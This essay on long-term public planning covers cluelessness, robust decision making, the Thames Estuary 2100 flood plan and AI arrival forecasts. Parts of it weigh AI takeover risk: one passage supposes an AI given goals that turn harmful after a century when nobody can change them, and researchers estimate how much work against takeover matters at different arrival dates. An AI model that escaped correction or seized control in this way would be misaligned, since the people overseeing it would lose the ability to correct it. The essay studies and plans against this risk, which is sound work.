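The result also depends on assuming that the cancellation rate stays constant after the first thousand years, that welfare adds up across people, and that the grant has no harmful side effects. It doesn't settle whether a two-hundred-year plan is worthwhile, because the model leaves out everything before about the year 3000. Extinction is harder to reverse than a change in institutions or values, so Tarsney expects preventing it to have longer-lasting effects than political reform. Anyone who proposes a reform for the sake of the distant future should therefore be able to explain why later politicians won't undo it.

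### When nobody knows whether an action helps or harms

Tarsney's grant raises the chance of survival, if only by a tiny amount. Philosophers including James Lenman and Hilary Greaves have written about a more basic problem known as "cluelessness," in which people may have no idea whether an action will make the far future better or worse.

Suppose a grant saves 100 lives soon. It will also either raise or lower, by one in a hundred billion, the chance that 25 trillion future people ever live, but nobody knows which. The distant effect is then worth 250 lives gained or lost. If both are equally likely, they cancel in expectation, which is the more benign form of washing out, and the planner can go by the 100 lives.

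Often, though, there are specific reasons to expect harm as well as benefit. Faster economic growth pays for better medicine but also brings dangerous technologies sooner. If the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that the distant effect is harmful, the grant still has an expected net benefit of 50 lives. At 75%, it has an expected net loss of 25. She may have no evidence that would help her choose between those figures, and more calculation won't supply any. Tarsney sets this difficulty aside by assuming that a rational person has one precise probability for every possibility. Without that assumption, the calculation may have no definite answer.

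Doubts about predicting the far future are older than longtermism. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that no rational person would be guided "by any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". He added that most people think they have acted rationally if they secure a balance of good within a few years, months or days.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that some choices should depend on their long-run effects but argues that such choices are much rarer than many longtermists suppose. Harris, who summarised the argument for the Global Priorities Institute, lists three reasons: the effects of most actions fade quickly, people often cannot predict the effects that might persist, and decision-makers may be unaware of an excellent long-term option even when one exists.

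Thorstad's argument may have less force for people with money to give away, because they need only one good long-term option. Greaves and MacAskill think, for instance, that people can predictably reduce the risk of extinction. A philanthropist who knows of a fund that does so has that option in every decision about where to give, however short-lived the effects of the others. This reply works much less well for a housing officer or a hospital manager, whose jobs limit their choices. It also assumes that the fund really does reduce the risk, which cluelessness puts in doubt. Thorstad's argument is therefore more useful for deciding how a government should divide its effort than as a reason to abandon long-term planning. Most departments can ignore the year 2300, provided that somebody looks for the few decisions that could still matter then.

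weeatquince reaches a similar view from practice, and suggests that planners can reasonably influence events for somewhere between ten years and a few hundred. Within that period they should try to keep society out of bad conditions that would be hard to escape.

### The kalah argument

*Against long term thinking* recommends thinking 10 to 50 years ahead, or at most 100. It argues against the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think about the next ten thousand years. The essay's main argument comes from a board game.

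In kalah, two players move stones around a small board and capture each other's. The game ends when one player has no stones left on their own side, and that player then takes all the stones on the opponent's side. This final capture seems to reward planning for the end from the start. As a high-school student, the essay's author wrote a program that played by searching through possible moves. When it searched four or five moves ahead, a human could easily beat it by letting it make small captures while preparing for the final one. After some improvements, it searched seven or eight moves ahead, still far short of a full game's 20 to 30. It then won every time by a wide margin, and usually made the final capture too.

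The essay explains that points near the end of an eight-move search tend to go to the player with plenty of safe moves, so maximising those points also gave the program control of the board. The program played only the first move of its plan and searched again on its next turn, so each search looked further into the game. By the time the search reached the end of the game, the program already had the control it needed to collect the windfall.

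The essay argues that strong AI will almost entirely determine who controls civilisation, and that it will arrive within 10 to 100 years if civilisation survives. It concludes that people should plan for the contest for control and leave later problems to whoever emerges from it. Climate change doesn't require a longer horizon, because it already matters within a century. To justify planning further ahead, someone would have to name a problem that affects only the distant future, or affects it differently from the near future.

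Repeated short plans can work well over a long period if each looks far enough ahead to account for what will give people more options later. That may be why the thirty-year limit on targets does less harm than it seems to. But the kalah program had a score that tracked control of the board, and societies have no equally good measure. National income, for example, could keep rising while people handed more and more decisions to machines and couldn't take them back.

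The argument fails where an early move is irreversible and its harm appears only beyond the planning window. In a game, for example, an opening move might gain three stones at once but make a loss of twenty unavoidable on move 15. A program that looks eight moves ahead counts only the gain. It first detects the loss on move 8, when it is too late to choose a different opening and replanning can't prevent the loss. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

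Something similar could happen with nuclear waste. Suppose engineers can choose between cheap containers that last 150 years and expensive ones that last ten thousand. Both are equally safe for the first hundred years, so a planner who looks only that far ahead buys the cheap ones. Fifty years later, a planner looking a hundred years ahead would foresee the leak, but by then the containers are in a sealed tunnel. A defender of the essay could answer that people with strong AI would dig them up easily. That is possible, but the tunnel's safety would then depend on an invention the engineers can't guarantee.

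That answer doesn't help if the mistake is in the AI itself. The people who build the first system capable of taking control might give it goals that produce good results for a century and terrible ones afterwards, when nobody can change them. They would have made the decisive choice within the hundred-year window, but the harm would come later, which is the kind of case that the essay's opponents are asked to find. The essay's argument is a good reason to concentrate work on the period before such a system exists, but the people doing that work still have to consider what the system might do after the hundred years are over.

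## How can a plan cope with a future nobody can forecast?

Planners who cannot forecast the next hundred years can still look for a plan that would work tolerably well in most possible futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) present a method for doing this, developed at RAND, an American policy research institute, which they call robust decision making. In a second method, adaptive pathways, planners decide in advance when they would switch from one course of action to another.

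Both methods are meant for deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely each possibility is, or how good each outcome would be. Lempert and colleagues count a decision as long-term only if events thirty or more years away could affect what people choose now. Fixed targets stop at roughly that point. Lempert and colleagues compare actions available today, partly by the options each action leaves open. They don't set a schedule for the later period because people living then will make their own decisions with better information.

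### Choosing by regret

Lempert and colleagues compare plans by their regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. A plan's regret in a particular future is the gap between its score and the score of the best available plan in that same future:

regret = best score any plan gets in that future − this plan's score in that future

Suppose a government wants to prepare for transformative AI but doesn't know whether it will arrive early or late. The government can launch a crash programme, build up expertise and institutions slowly, or do some of each. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

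| Plan | Score if AI arrives early | Score if AI arrives late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 8 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Slow build-up | 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Mixture | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mixture is never the best plan, but it always scores within two points of the best. Savage's rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best one. Planners who follow this rule would choose the mixture without estimating how likely early arrival is.

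The mixture also has the highest expected score over a wide range of probabilities. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the expected scores are 3 + 5*p* for the crash programme, 10 − 9*p* for the slow build-up and 8 − 2*p* for the mixture. The mixture beats the slow build-up when *p* is above 2/7 and beats the crash programme when *p* is below 5/7. Two officials who put the chance at 30% and 70% disagree widely about AI but should choose the same plan. An official who is confident that the chance is only 10% should still prefer the slow build-up, which has an expected score of 9.1 against 7.8 for the mixture. The government therefore needs to judge only whether the chance lies between about 29% and 71%, rather than forecast it precisely.

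### How RAND tested strategies for the century

Real decisions involve far more than two futures and three plans. In robust decision making, people first list the possible actions, the uncertainties and the ways of judging success. A computer then generates many futures, runs a candidate strategy through them and searches for those in which the strategy has high regret. People look at what went wrong, design a better strategy and start again. They use the computer mainly to find counterexamples that they would otherwise overlook or prefer not to think about.

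Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method by asking how the world could grow richer during the twenty-first century without ruining its environment. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South and has 43 adjustable inputs. Pollution above a certain threshold damages the environment, but nobody in the model can tell where the threshold is until they have crossed it. The main policy is to speed up "decoupling", the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output.

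They scored each outcome by the average yearly improvement in people's condition. They used four versions of the score because people disagree about whether to count the whole world or only the North, and whether to include environmental damage. On the version that covers income and longevity worldwide, the twentieth century scores 2.1%, while the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1%. A regret of one percentage point is therefore roughly the difference between the twentieth century as it was and a hundred years of depression and world war.

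The first candidates were 16 fixed strategies, which speed up decoupling by zero, one, two or four percentage points a year in each region. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, adds one point everywhere. It did well in versions of three well-known scenarios from the Global Scenario Group, a team of environmental researchers, with a regret of no more than 0.1% on any of the four scores. A planner who used only those scenarios could have chosen it. But it failed catastrophically in a slightly different version of the bleakest one. When the computer searched the full range of futures, all 16 strategies failed badly on at least one score. The modest ones did too little where the environment was in danger, and the aggressive ones wasted money where the problem would largely have gone away without them.

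The team then tried strategies that adjust every year. No Increase requires decoupling to keep pace with economic growth from 2010, whatever that costs. Safety Valve has the same goal but relaxes it in any year when meeting it would cost more than 1% of GDP. The table describes the futures in which the computer found each strategy's largest regret.

| Strategy | What goes wrong | Its score | Best available score | Regret |
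|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Increase | Cutting pollution in the South costs about ten times as much as in the past, and the target wrecks the economy there | −7% | 6% | 13 points |
| Safety Valve | Cutting pollution is expensive, so pollution grows and causes waves of epidemics | −10% | −2% | 8 points |

In a final test, Lempert and colleagues ran Safety Valve through 2,278 futures. Its regret exceeded two percentage points in 51 of them, or about 2%. In those 51, the best alternative was a strategy that sets looser targets but enforces them at any cost. Lempert and colleagues calculated that policymakers should switch to that strategy only if they thought each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 together would then have a probability of about 18%. A minister could more easily judge whether those futures are that likely than assign probabilities to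 all 43 inputs.

They also asked a panel of RAND experts to think of surprises that might defeat the strategy. The panel suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and care nothing for what people value today. None of these changed the results much.

Safety Valve has low regret in 98% of the futures, but that share depends on which futures the analysts generated, so it isn't the probability that Safety Valve will work. Wonderland also leaves out policies that might matter a great deal, such as education and scientific research. The analysts say they are demonstrating a method and make no recommendations about sustainable development. Their study gives good evidence that the method can expose weaknesses in a plan that looks safe in three scenarios, but it doesn't test whether governments that use the method get better results.

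### Deciding in advance when to switch

Safety Valve contains a rule for changing course if costs rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) extended that idea to a sequence of actions over many decades. In this approach, planners start with a vision of the future, commit to some short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones.

The framework depends on knowing the conditions under which each action will stop working. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only until the sea rises by a certain amount. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this limit an adaptation tipping point. Planners can often work out where a tipping point lies even when they have no idea when it will be reached. A wall that can withstand 50 centimetres of sea-level rise will last a hundred years if the sea rises by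 5 millimetres a year, and fifty years if it rises by 10.

Planners also need to know what they could do next, so they draw the possible sequences of actions on a diagram like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis. Each line is an action, and it ends at that action's tipping point. Before then, planners can switch to another line, such as a higher wall or a movable barrier. Some choices rule out later actions. For instance, if a council allows houses on the only land wide enough for a bigger embankment, that line disappears from the map. The map can also show opportunities, such as raising a wall cheaply when the road on top of it needs rebuilding.

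To know when to change, planners watch signposts, which are measurements such as the local sea level. A trigger is the reading at which they must act, and it has to come well before the tipping point because building takes time. Suppose it takes twenty years to plan and build a replacement for the 50-centimetre wall. If the sea is rising by 5 millimetres a year, it will rise another 10 centimetres during that time, so work must start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, work must start at 30. In general:

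trigger = tipping point − (speed of change × time needed to respond)

Planners can also take hedging actions early to limit the damage if an uncertain threat proves real. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* illustrates its approach with a water management plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, and concludes only that the approach is worth testing and using further.

### The Thames Estuary plan

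The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used this approach in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan since 2012. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321bn of residential property, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

Nobody knows how far the sea will rise. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a rise of up to 1.15 metres in the estuary by 2100 under the higher scenario in the 2018 national climate projections. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a newer study, led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, that projects a rise around Britain's coasts of 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", in which ice sheets become unstable, the rise exceeds 15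 metres by 2300. The figures for 2100 cover different areas and rest on different assumptions about the climate, but a planner who took them all seriously would have to prepare for anything from 0.4 to 1.15 metres.

The plan gives firm instructions for the near term and leaves the largest decision for later. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*, the work until 2035 is to maintain and improve existing defences, monitor the estuary, and protect the land that future defences will need. Between 2035 and 2050 the Agency will raise flood walls and embankments. In about 2040 it will choose among seven options for the Thames Barrier, the row of movable gates that protects London from tidal surges. The chosen option should be in place by 2070.

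Every five years, the Agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and the number of people and properties on the floodplain. It fully reviews the plan every ten years. After a review, it can switch to another pathway, revise its recommendations, or keep them and change the dates. In its 2021 review, the Agency found that sea-level rise had accelerated in recent decades and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster.

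The Thames Estuary 2100 plan changed its deadlines but kept all seven options open. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the plan brought forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by fifteen years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040.

The upstream work is urgent because the Thames Barrier will be closing too often to be maintained before the sea is high enough to overtop it. Engineers need the gates open for long enough to service them, so the barrier can close no more than about 50 times a year on average. Rising seas make closures more frequent. The Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* adds that the Agency now also uses the barrier against river floods further upstream than its designers intended. Higher walls upstream would let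 the Agency leave the gates open during more high tides, as its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains.

The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026, according to the update log of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, which relays the report, says that the gates have closed more than 220 times since 1983 and may close 50 times a year by 2035. The Financial Times relied on unnamed officials, so its report needs confirmation. In 2023 the Agency still expected the barrier to protect London until 2070, as the BBC's *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency* reported.

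If the officials are right, the barrier will reach its limit on closures fifteen years before the deadline for the upstream work. That would also leave only ten to twenty years, instead of thirty, between choosing a replacement in 2040 and needing it. The existing barrier came into use about thirty years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. The Agency would probably have to bring the decision forward again, which the plan allows. So far, though, reviews have only moved dates, and the plan's hardest test will be whether a government pays for a new barrier when the Agency asks for one.

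### Where these methods can mislead

The results of robust decision making depend on which futures the analysts include. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that turns out to matter, because people can later inspect the important ones and remove any that make no sense. This is sensible when the aim is to find weaknesses, but risky if someone then applies Savage's rule mechanically, because the rule does not weight futures by likelihood.

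Suppose an analyst adds a third future to the invented AI example, in which AI arrives so soon that only the crash programme is ready. The scores in this future are 9 for the crash programme, 0 for the slow build-up and 1 for the mixture. The mixture's largest regret rises from 2 to 8, while the crash programme's remains 7. Savage's rule now selects the crash programme, even if the new future has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

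Adding a plan can change the result too. With the original two futures, somebody might propose a gamble that scores 0 if AI arrives early and 16 if it arrives late. The best score for late arrival would then be 16, so the mixture's regret there would rise to 8. The slow build-up's largest regret would still be 7, so the rule would now rank it above the mixture, although neither plan has changed. Lempert and colleagues note other problems that Savage himself recognised, including that participants can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to each future. They try to avoid these problems by showing decision-makers where each strategy fails and leaving the choice to them. This helps, but decision-makers still have to make judgements about probabilities.

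Low regret can also make a half-measure look better than it is. Suppose a score below 7 in the AI example means a catastrophe. The mixture scores 6 if AI arrives early, so it succeeds only if AI arrives late, exactly like the slow build-up, even though its regret is only 2. Similarly, in the RAND results, Safety Valve's largest regret was smaller than No Increase's, but the outcome was worse, at −10% compared with −7%. Regret measures how much better people could have done, so it can be small in a future where everything goes terribly. Anyone planning for existential risks should therefore look at outcomes as well as regrets.

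Preferring plans that do tolerably well in every scenario may also discourage governments from bold projects. Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness suits people who want to avoid large losses better than it suits entrepreneurs, who may risk a great deal for a small chance of great wealth. One of their own examples of successful long-term policy is the American decision in the 1860s to offer huge incentives for risky transcontinental railways, when a cautious analyst might well have recommended a shorter line.

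Adaptive plans have a different weakness, because a trigger is useless if conditions change faster than people can respond. In the sea-wall example, a rise of 25 millimetres a year would use up the 50 centimetres in the twenty years it takes to build a replacement. The trigger would have to be set at zero, so the only safe choice would be to start building now. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* notes that most of the experience with these methods comes from water management. The sea usually rises slowly enough for engineers to measure the change, debate a response and build it.

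AI may allow much less time. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every six months and a government needs two years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it. The capability would double four times in that period, so officials would have to start acting when it was at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. Few voters or ministers would see a reason to act that early, and a sudden advance could skip that trigger.

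Preparation can shorten the delay. If the government had already drafted the law and trained the inspectors, and needed only six months to put them to work, it could wait until the capability reached half the dangerous level. The evidence of danger would be much clearer by then, so the government would be less likely to impose expensive rules for nothing. For fast-moving threats, much of an adaptive plan's value therefore comes from work done before any trigger is reached, though some of that work may prove unnecessary.

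## What does uncertainty about superintelligence do to long plans?

Preparation for powerful AI is useful only if people finish it in time, and forecasters disagree by decades about how much time is left. This uncertainty also affects plans unrelated to AI. If machines take over most research and engineering in the 2030s, a plan for forests or flood walls in 2080 might become much cheaper to carry out. It might also become pointless, or impossible because nobody is left in a position to follow it.

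### What forecasters expect

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Many timelines are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Forecasters define AGI in different ways, so a forecast date means little without the definition used.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, gives the earliest dates. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes superintelligence emerging during that year. On 10 November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its dates much earlier. *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (TechBullion, 2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were more cautious early in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute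 surveyed its expert panel in April and May, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, adds a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
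| AI Futures Project | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | AGI | 25% chance by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
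| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and the institute's median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The dates in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Full automation requires engineers to build the machines and firms to adopt them, though Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can alone shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

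Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. By April 2026 he had brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the project reported little further change, and the forecasts in the table came three months later.

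The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers investigated the AI company Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of their models had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

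Outsiders cannot fully check this evidence because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Other data suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that when staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, it handles much shorter tasks than benchmark results imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts predicted. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published figures of the same quality, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's.

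Recent experience counts against the slowest forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen. This is only a moderate reason to suspect that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI, because people who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones, and nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI's date before it arrives.

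### Ord's case for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that planners should stop trying to decide whether the short or the long forecasts are right. He asks when AI will become transformative, meaning that it could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because reaching it would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results.

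Ord gives two reasons for spreading one's expectations over many years. First, well-informed people from different fields disagree, and someone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Second, the experts are themselves very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he put the chance of this happening by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

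Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. An official who prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord's own forecast is wider still. Its median is 2038, with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

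The argument from disagreement works best when both sides have the same evidence. By November their evidence differed more, because METR had seen internal Anthropic data that most forecasters had not. But even someone who trusts one expert much more than another can remain quite uncertain. Suppose one expert gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2028 and another gives 4%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the chance at 32%. Someone who trusts the first three times as much should put it at 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that it comes later.

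Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive. A minister might pick whichever credible date suits existing policy, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or officials might wait for the experts to agree, which probably won't happen until superintelligence is about to arrive. Ord wants governments to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because society would be least prepared for it.

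The world may also be very different by the time advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in 2035, Ord expects different people in power and possibly different leading companies, and he thinks unemployment from AI may have changed what voters will accept. A plan that depends on today's officials or firms would then lose much of its value. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He would reject any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that has no fallback if AI takes longer.

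### When a slow project is still worth starting

Ord nearly decided against writing another book because he feared that transformative AI would arrive too soon. A book takes about five years to have much influence, including the time to plan, write and publish it. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within those five years. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the project keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

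The same reasoning works for any slow project. Let *F* be the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project pays off, and let *m* be how many times as much good it would do as an immediate project that costs the same. If early arrival wipes out the benefit, the slow project is worth *m* × (1 − *F*), and the immediate one is worth 1. The slow project is better when

*F* < 1 − 1/*m*

Suppose a university could train a group of specialists who would do three times as much good as a quick policy report (*m* = 3), but only after ten years. Training them is the better choice unless the chance of AI arriving within those ten years is above two thirds. Ord's median forecast is twelve years away, so on his forecast the chance is below one half and the training is worth at least 1.5 times as much as the report. Someone who put the chance at 80% would value the training at only 0.6 times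 as much as the report, and should write the report.

| Years until the project pays off | Ord's chance that transformative AI comes first | How many times as valuable the project must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 12 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 |

On Ord's figures in the last row, doubt about AI counts against a century-long project less than ordinary discounting does. At a constant discount rate of 3.5%, a benefit that arrives in a century has to be about 31 times as large as one today to count equally. A planner who accepts both the doubt and the discount rate has to apply both.

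The formula assumes that the arrival of AI destroys all of a project's value, which is often too pessimistic. Half-trained specialists might still be useful in a crisis. If the university keeps a quarter of the benefit when AI arrives early, training them is the better choice until the chance of early arrival reaches 89%. A flood barrier would still hold back water after transformative AI arrives, though engineers might then be able to build one far more cheaply. Ord's forecast gives a slightly better than even chance that such AI will exist by 2040, when the Environment Agency is due to choose the future of the Thames Barrier. Preparing still makes sense, because London will need the barrier if AI comes later, and the agency can revise the plan if it comes sooner.

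Ord expects AI safety to receive more attention in future, so an extra person probably contributes more now than later, which also favours quick work. If that makes the policy report worth 1.5 instead of 1, the specialists are the better choice only when the chance of early arrival is below one half. Ord thinks this effect sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI. In support, he cites projects that needed years to grow. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord had never heard of, and it now has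 hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how large the gains can be, but not how often such projects succeed, because Ord chose them knowing that they had succeeded.

### Does work count for more if AI comes soon?

A policy report might do much more good if AI arrives soon, when few people have prepared, than if it arrives later. So far we have treated the report as equally useful in both cases. An effort's leverage is the amount of good it does if a particular scenario turns out to be the real one. If the report would do twice as much good if AI arrives early, the threshold for the ten-year training scheme falls from 67% to 50%. If it would do four times as much, the threshold falls to 33%.

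In a rough research note, two researchers at the organisation that published Ord's essay consider three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the date is early, the risk of AI takeover is probably higher, and fewer people are working to prevent it. People who work on AI safety also have close contacts with the leading companies, but they might lose these if governments took over the projects or China moved ahead.

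If superintelligence arrives later, there is more time to train people and raise money. The researchers estimate that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. A later arrival would probably also mean slower change once AI research is automated, so institutions would have longer to react.

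The researchers add a consideration that they think others have neglected, which is how good the future would be if people did prevent a takeover. Their reasoning amounts to this:

benefit = chance that the scenario is real × reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

They estimate only the last term, on a scale where 0 is a future in which AI takes over and 1 is the best future people could achieve. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best, and that people must avoid four kinds of failure in the next century or so to reach one. Each probability below assumes success in the rows above it. Each pair lists the first researcher's estimate, then the second's.

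| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or bioweapons | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Reflecting on those values and combining them well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
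| Value of the future, as printed in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The value of the future is the product of the four probabilities. The first researcher's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. This correction reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order of the three dates.

The estimates in the first row depend heavily on judgements about politics. For 2027, the first researcher gives China a 10% chance of gaining enough of a lead to dominate the world, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow in half of those cases. The researcher gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, and a 22% chance of a coup or something similar if it gets one. Together these give a 24% risk of extreme concentration of power. By 2045 the chance of a Chinese lead has risen to 50% and accounts for nearly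 all of the risk, so a reader with different expectations of China would reach a different estimate.

Both researchers rate the 2035 scenario highest. By the first researcher's figures, the future is worth 29% more in that scenario than in the 2027 one, and by the second's, 54% more. Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would therefore need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. The researchers think that people who already know the field well and can start work today may manage that, and advise them to focus on scenarios in which AI arrives early.

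The researchers advise funders to look further ahead, to around 2035. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, a shortage of skilled people will limit what anyone can achieve, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by then. With eight more years, funders could build up organisations gradually. They might also be able to hire almost unlimited numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. For work that aims to improve a future without AI takeover, rather than to prevent takeover, the researchers tentatively suggest planning for about 2045, because people are more likely to have avoided takeover if advanced AI arrives that late.

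This advice leaves out how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by two points in the 2027 scenario and by one point in the 2035 scenario. On the first set of estimates, her work is worth 0.42 in 2027 and 0.27 in 2035, so 2027 has the higher leverage. But if she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the 2035 figure doubles to 0.54 relative to 0.42 for 2027, and she should plan for 2035.

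The researchers describe many of their inputs as guesses that they cannot fully explain. Their absolute values differ by a factor of three to five, and some of the ordering could easily change too. If the first researcher raised only the last probability for 2045, from 40% to the 55% given for 2035, the value for 2045 would be 0.22, slightly above the value for 2027. Their agreement that 2035 is best is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they discussed the arguments with each other. Still, the note gives a good reason to doubt that early scenarios always deserve priority. Its advice to funders depends less on the numbers than on the difficulty of spending a lot of money quickly.

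### Investments that pay whenever AI arrives

Some preparations are useful over a wide range of dates, so officials can start them without choosing a forecast. Sarma and colleagues look for these, much as earlier RAND analysts looked for low-regret strategies. (Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. All of these would still be useful if AI arrived through a method nobody uses today.

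Other policies make sense only if powerful AI arrives within a certain period. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near future are assuming that it is close, while those who wait to see how AI affects jobs are assuming that it is not. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and say what would change their minds. For example, the longer forecasts would need reconsidering if AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it had automated more than half of AI research.

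A common argument for preparing early is that too little preparation does far more harm than too much. If superintelligence arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has built safeguards, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the government has merely bought some expertise and testing equipment sooner than it needed to. Sarma and colleagues object that excessive caution does harm that is harder to see. Rules that come too soon can protect large firms from new competitors, and nobody can measure how much research they prevent.

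The argument can also justify almost any expense if officials can choose both the probability and the size of the disaster. A 1% annual chance of an avoidable £1 trillion loss would justify spending up to £10bn a year to remove it, and so would a 0.1% annual chance of a £10 trillion loss. The case is much stronger for measures that are useful even if the disaster never threatens, such as an evaluation team, than for a rule whose only benefit is preventing it.

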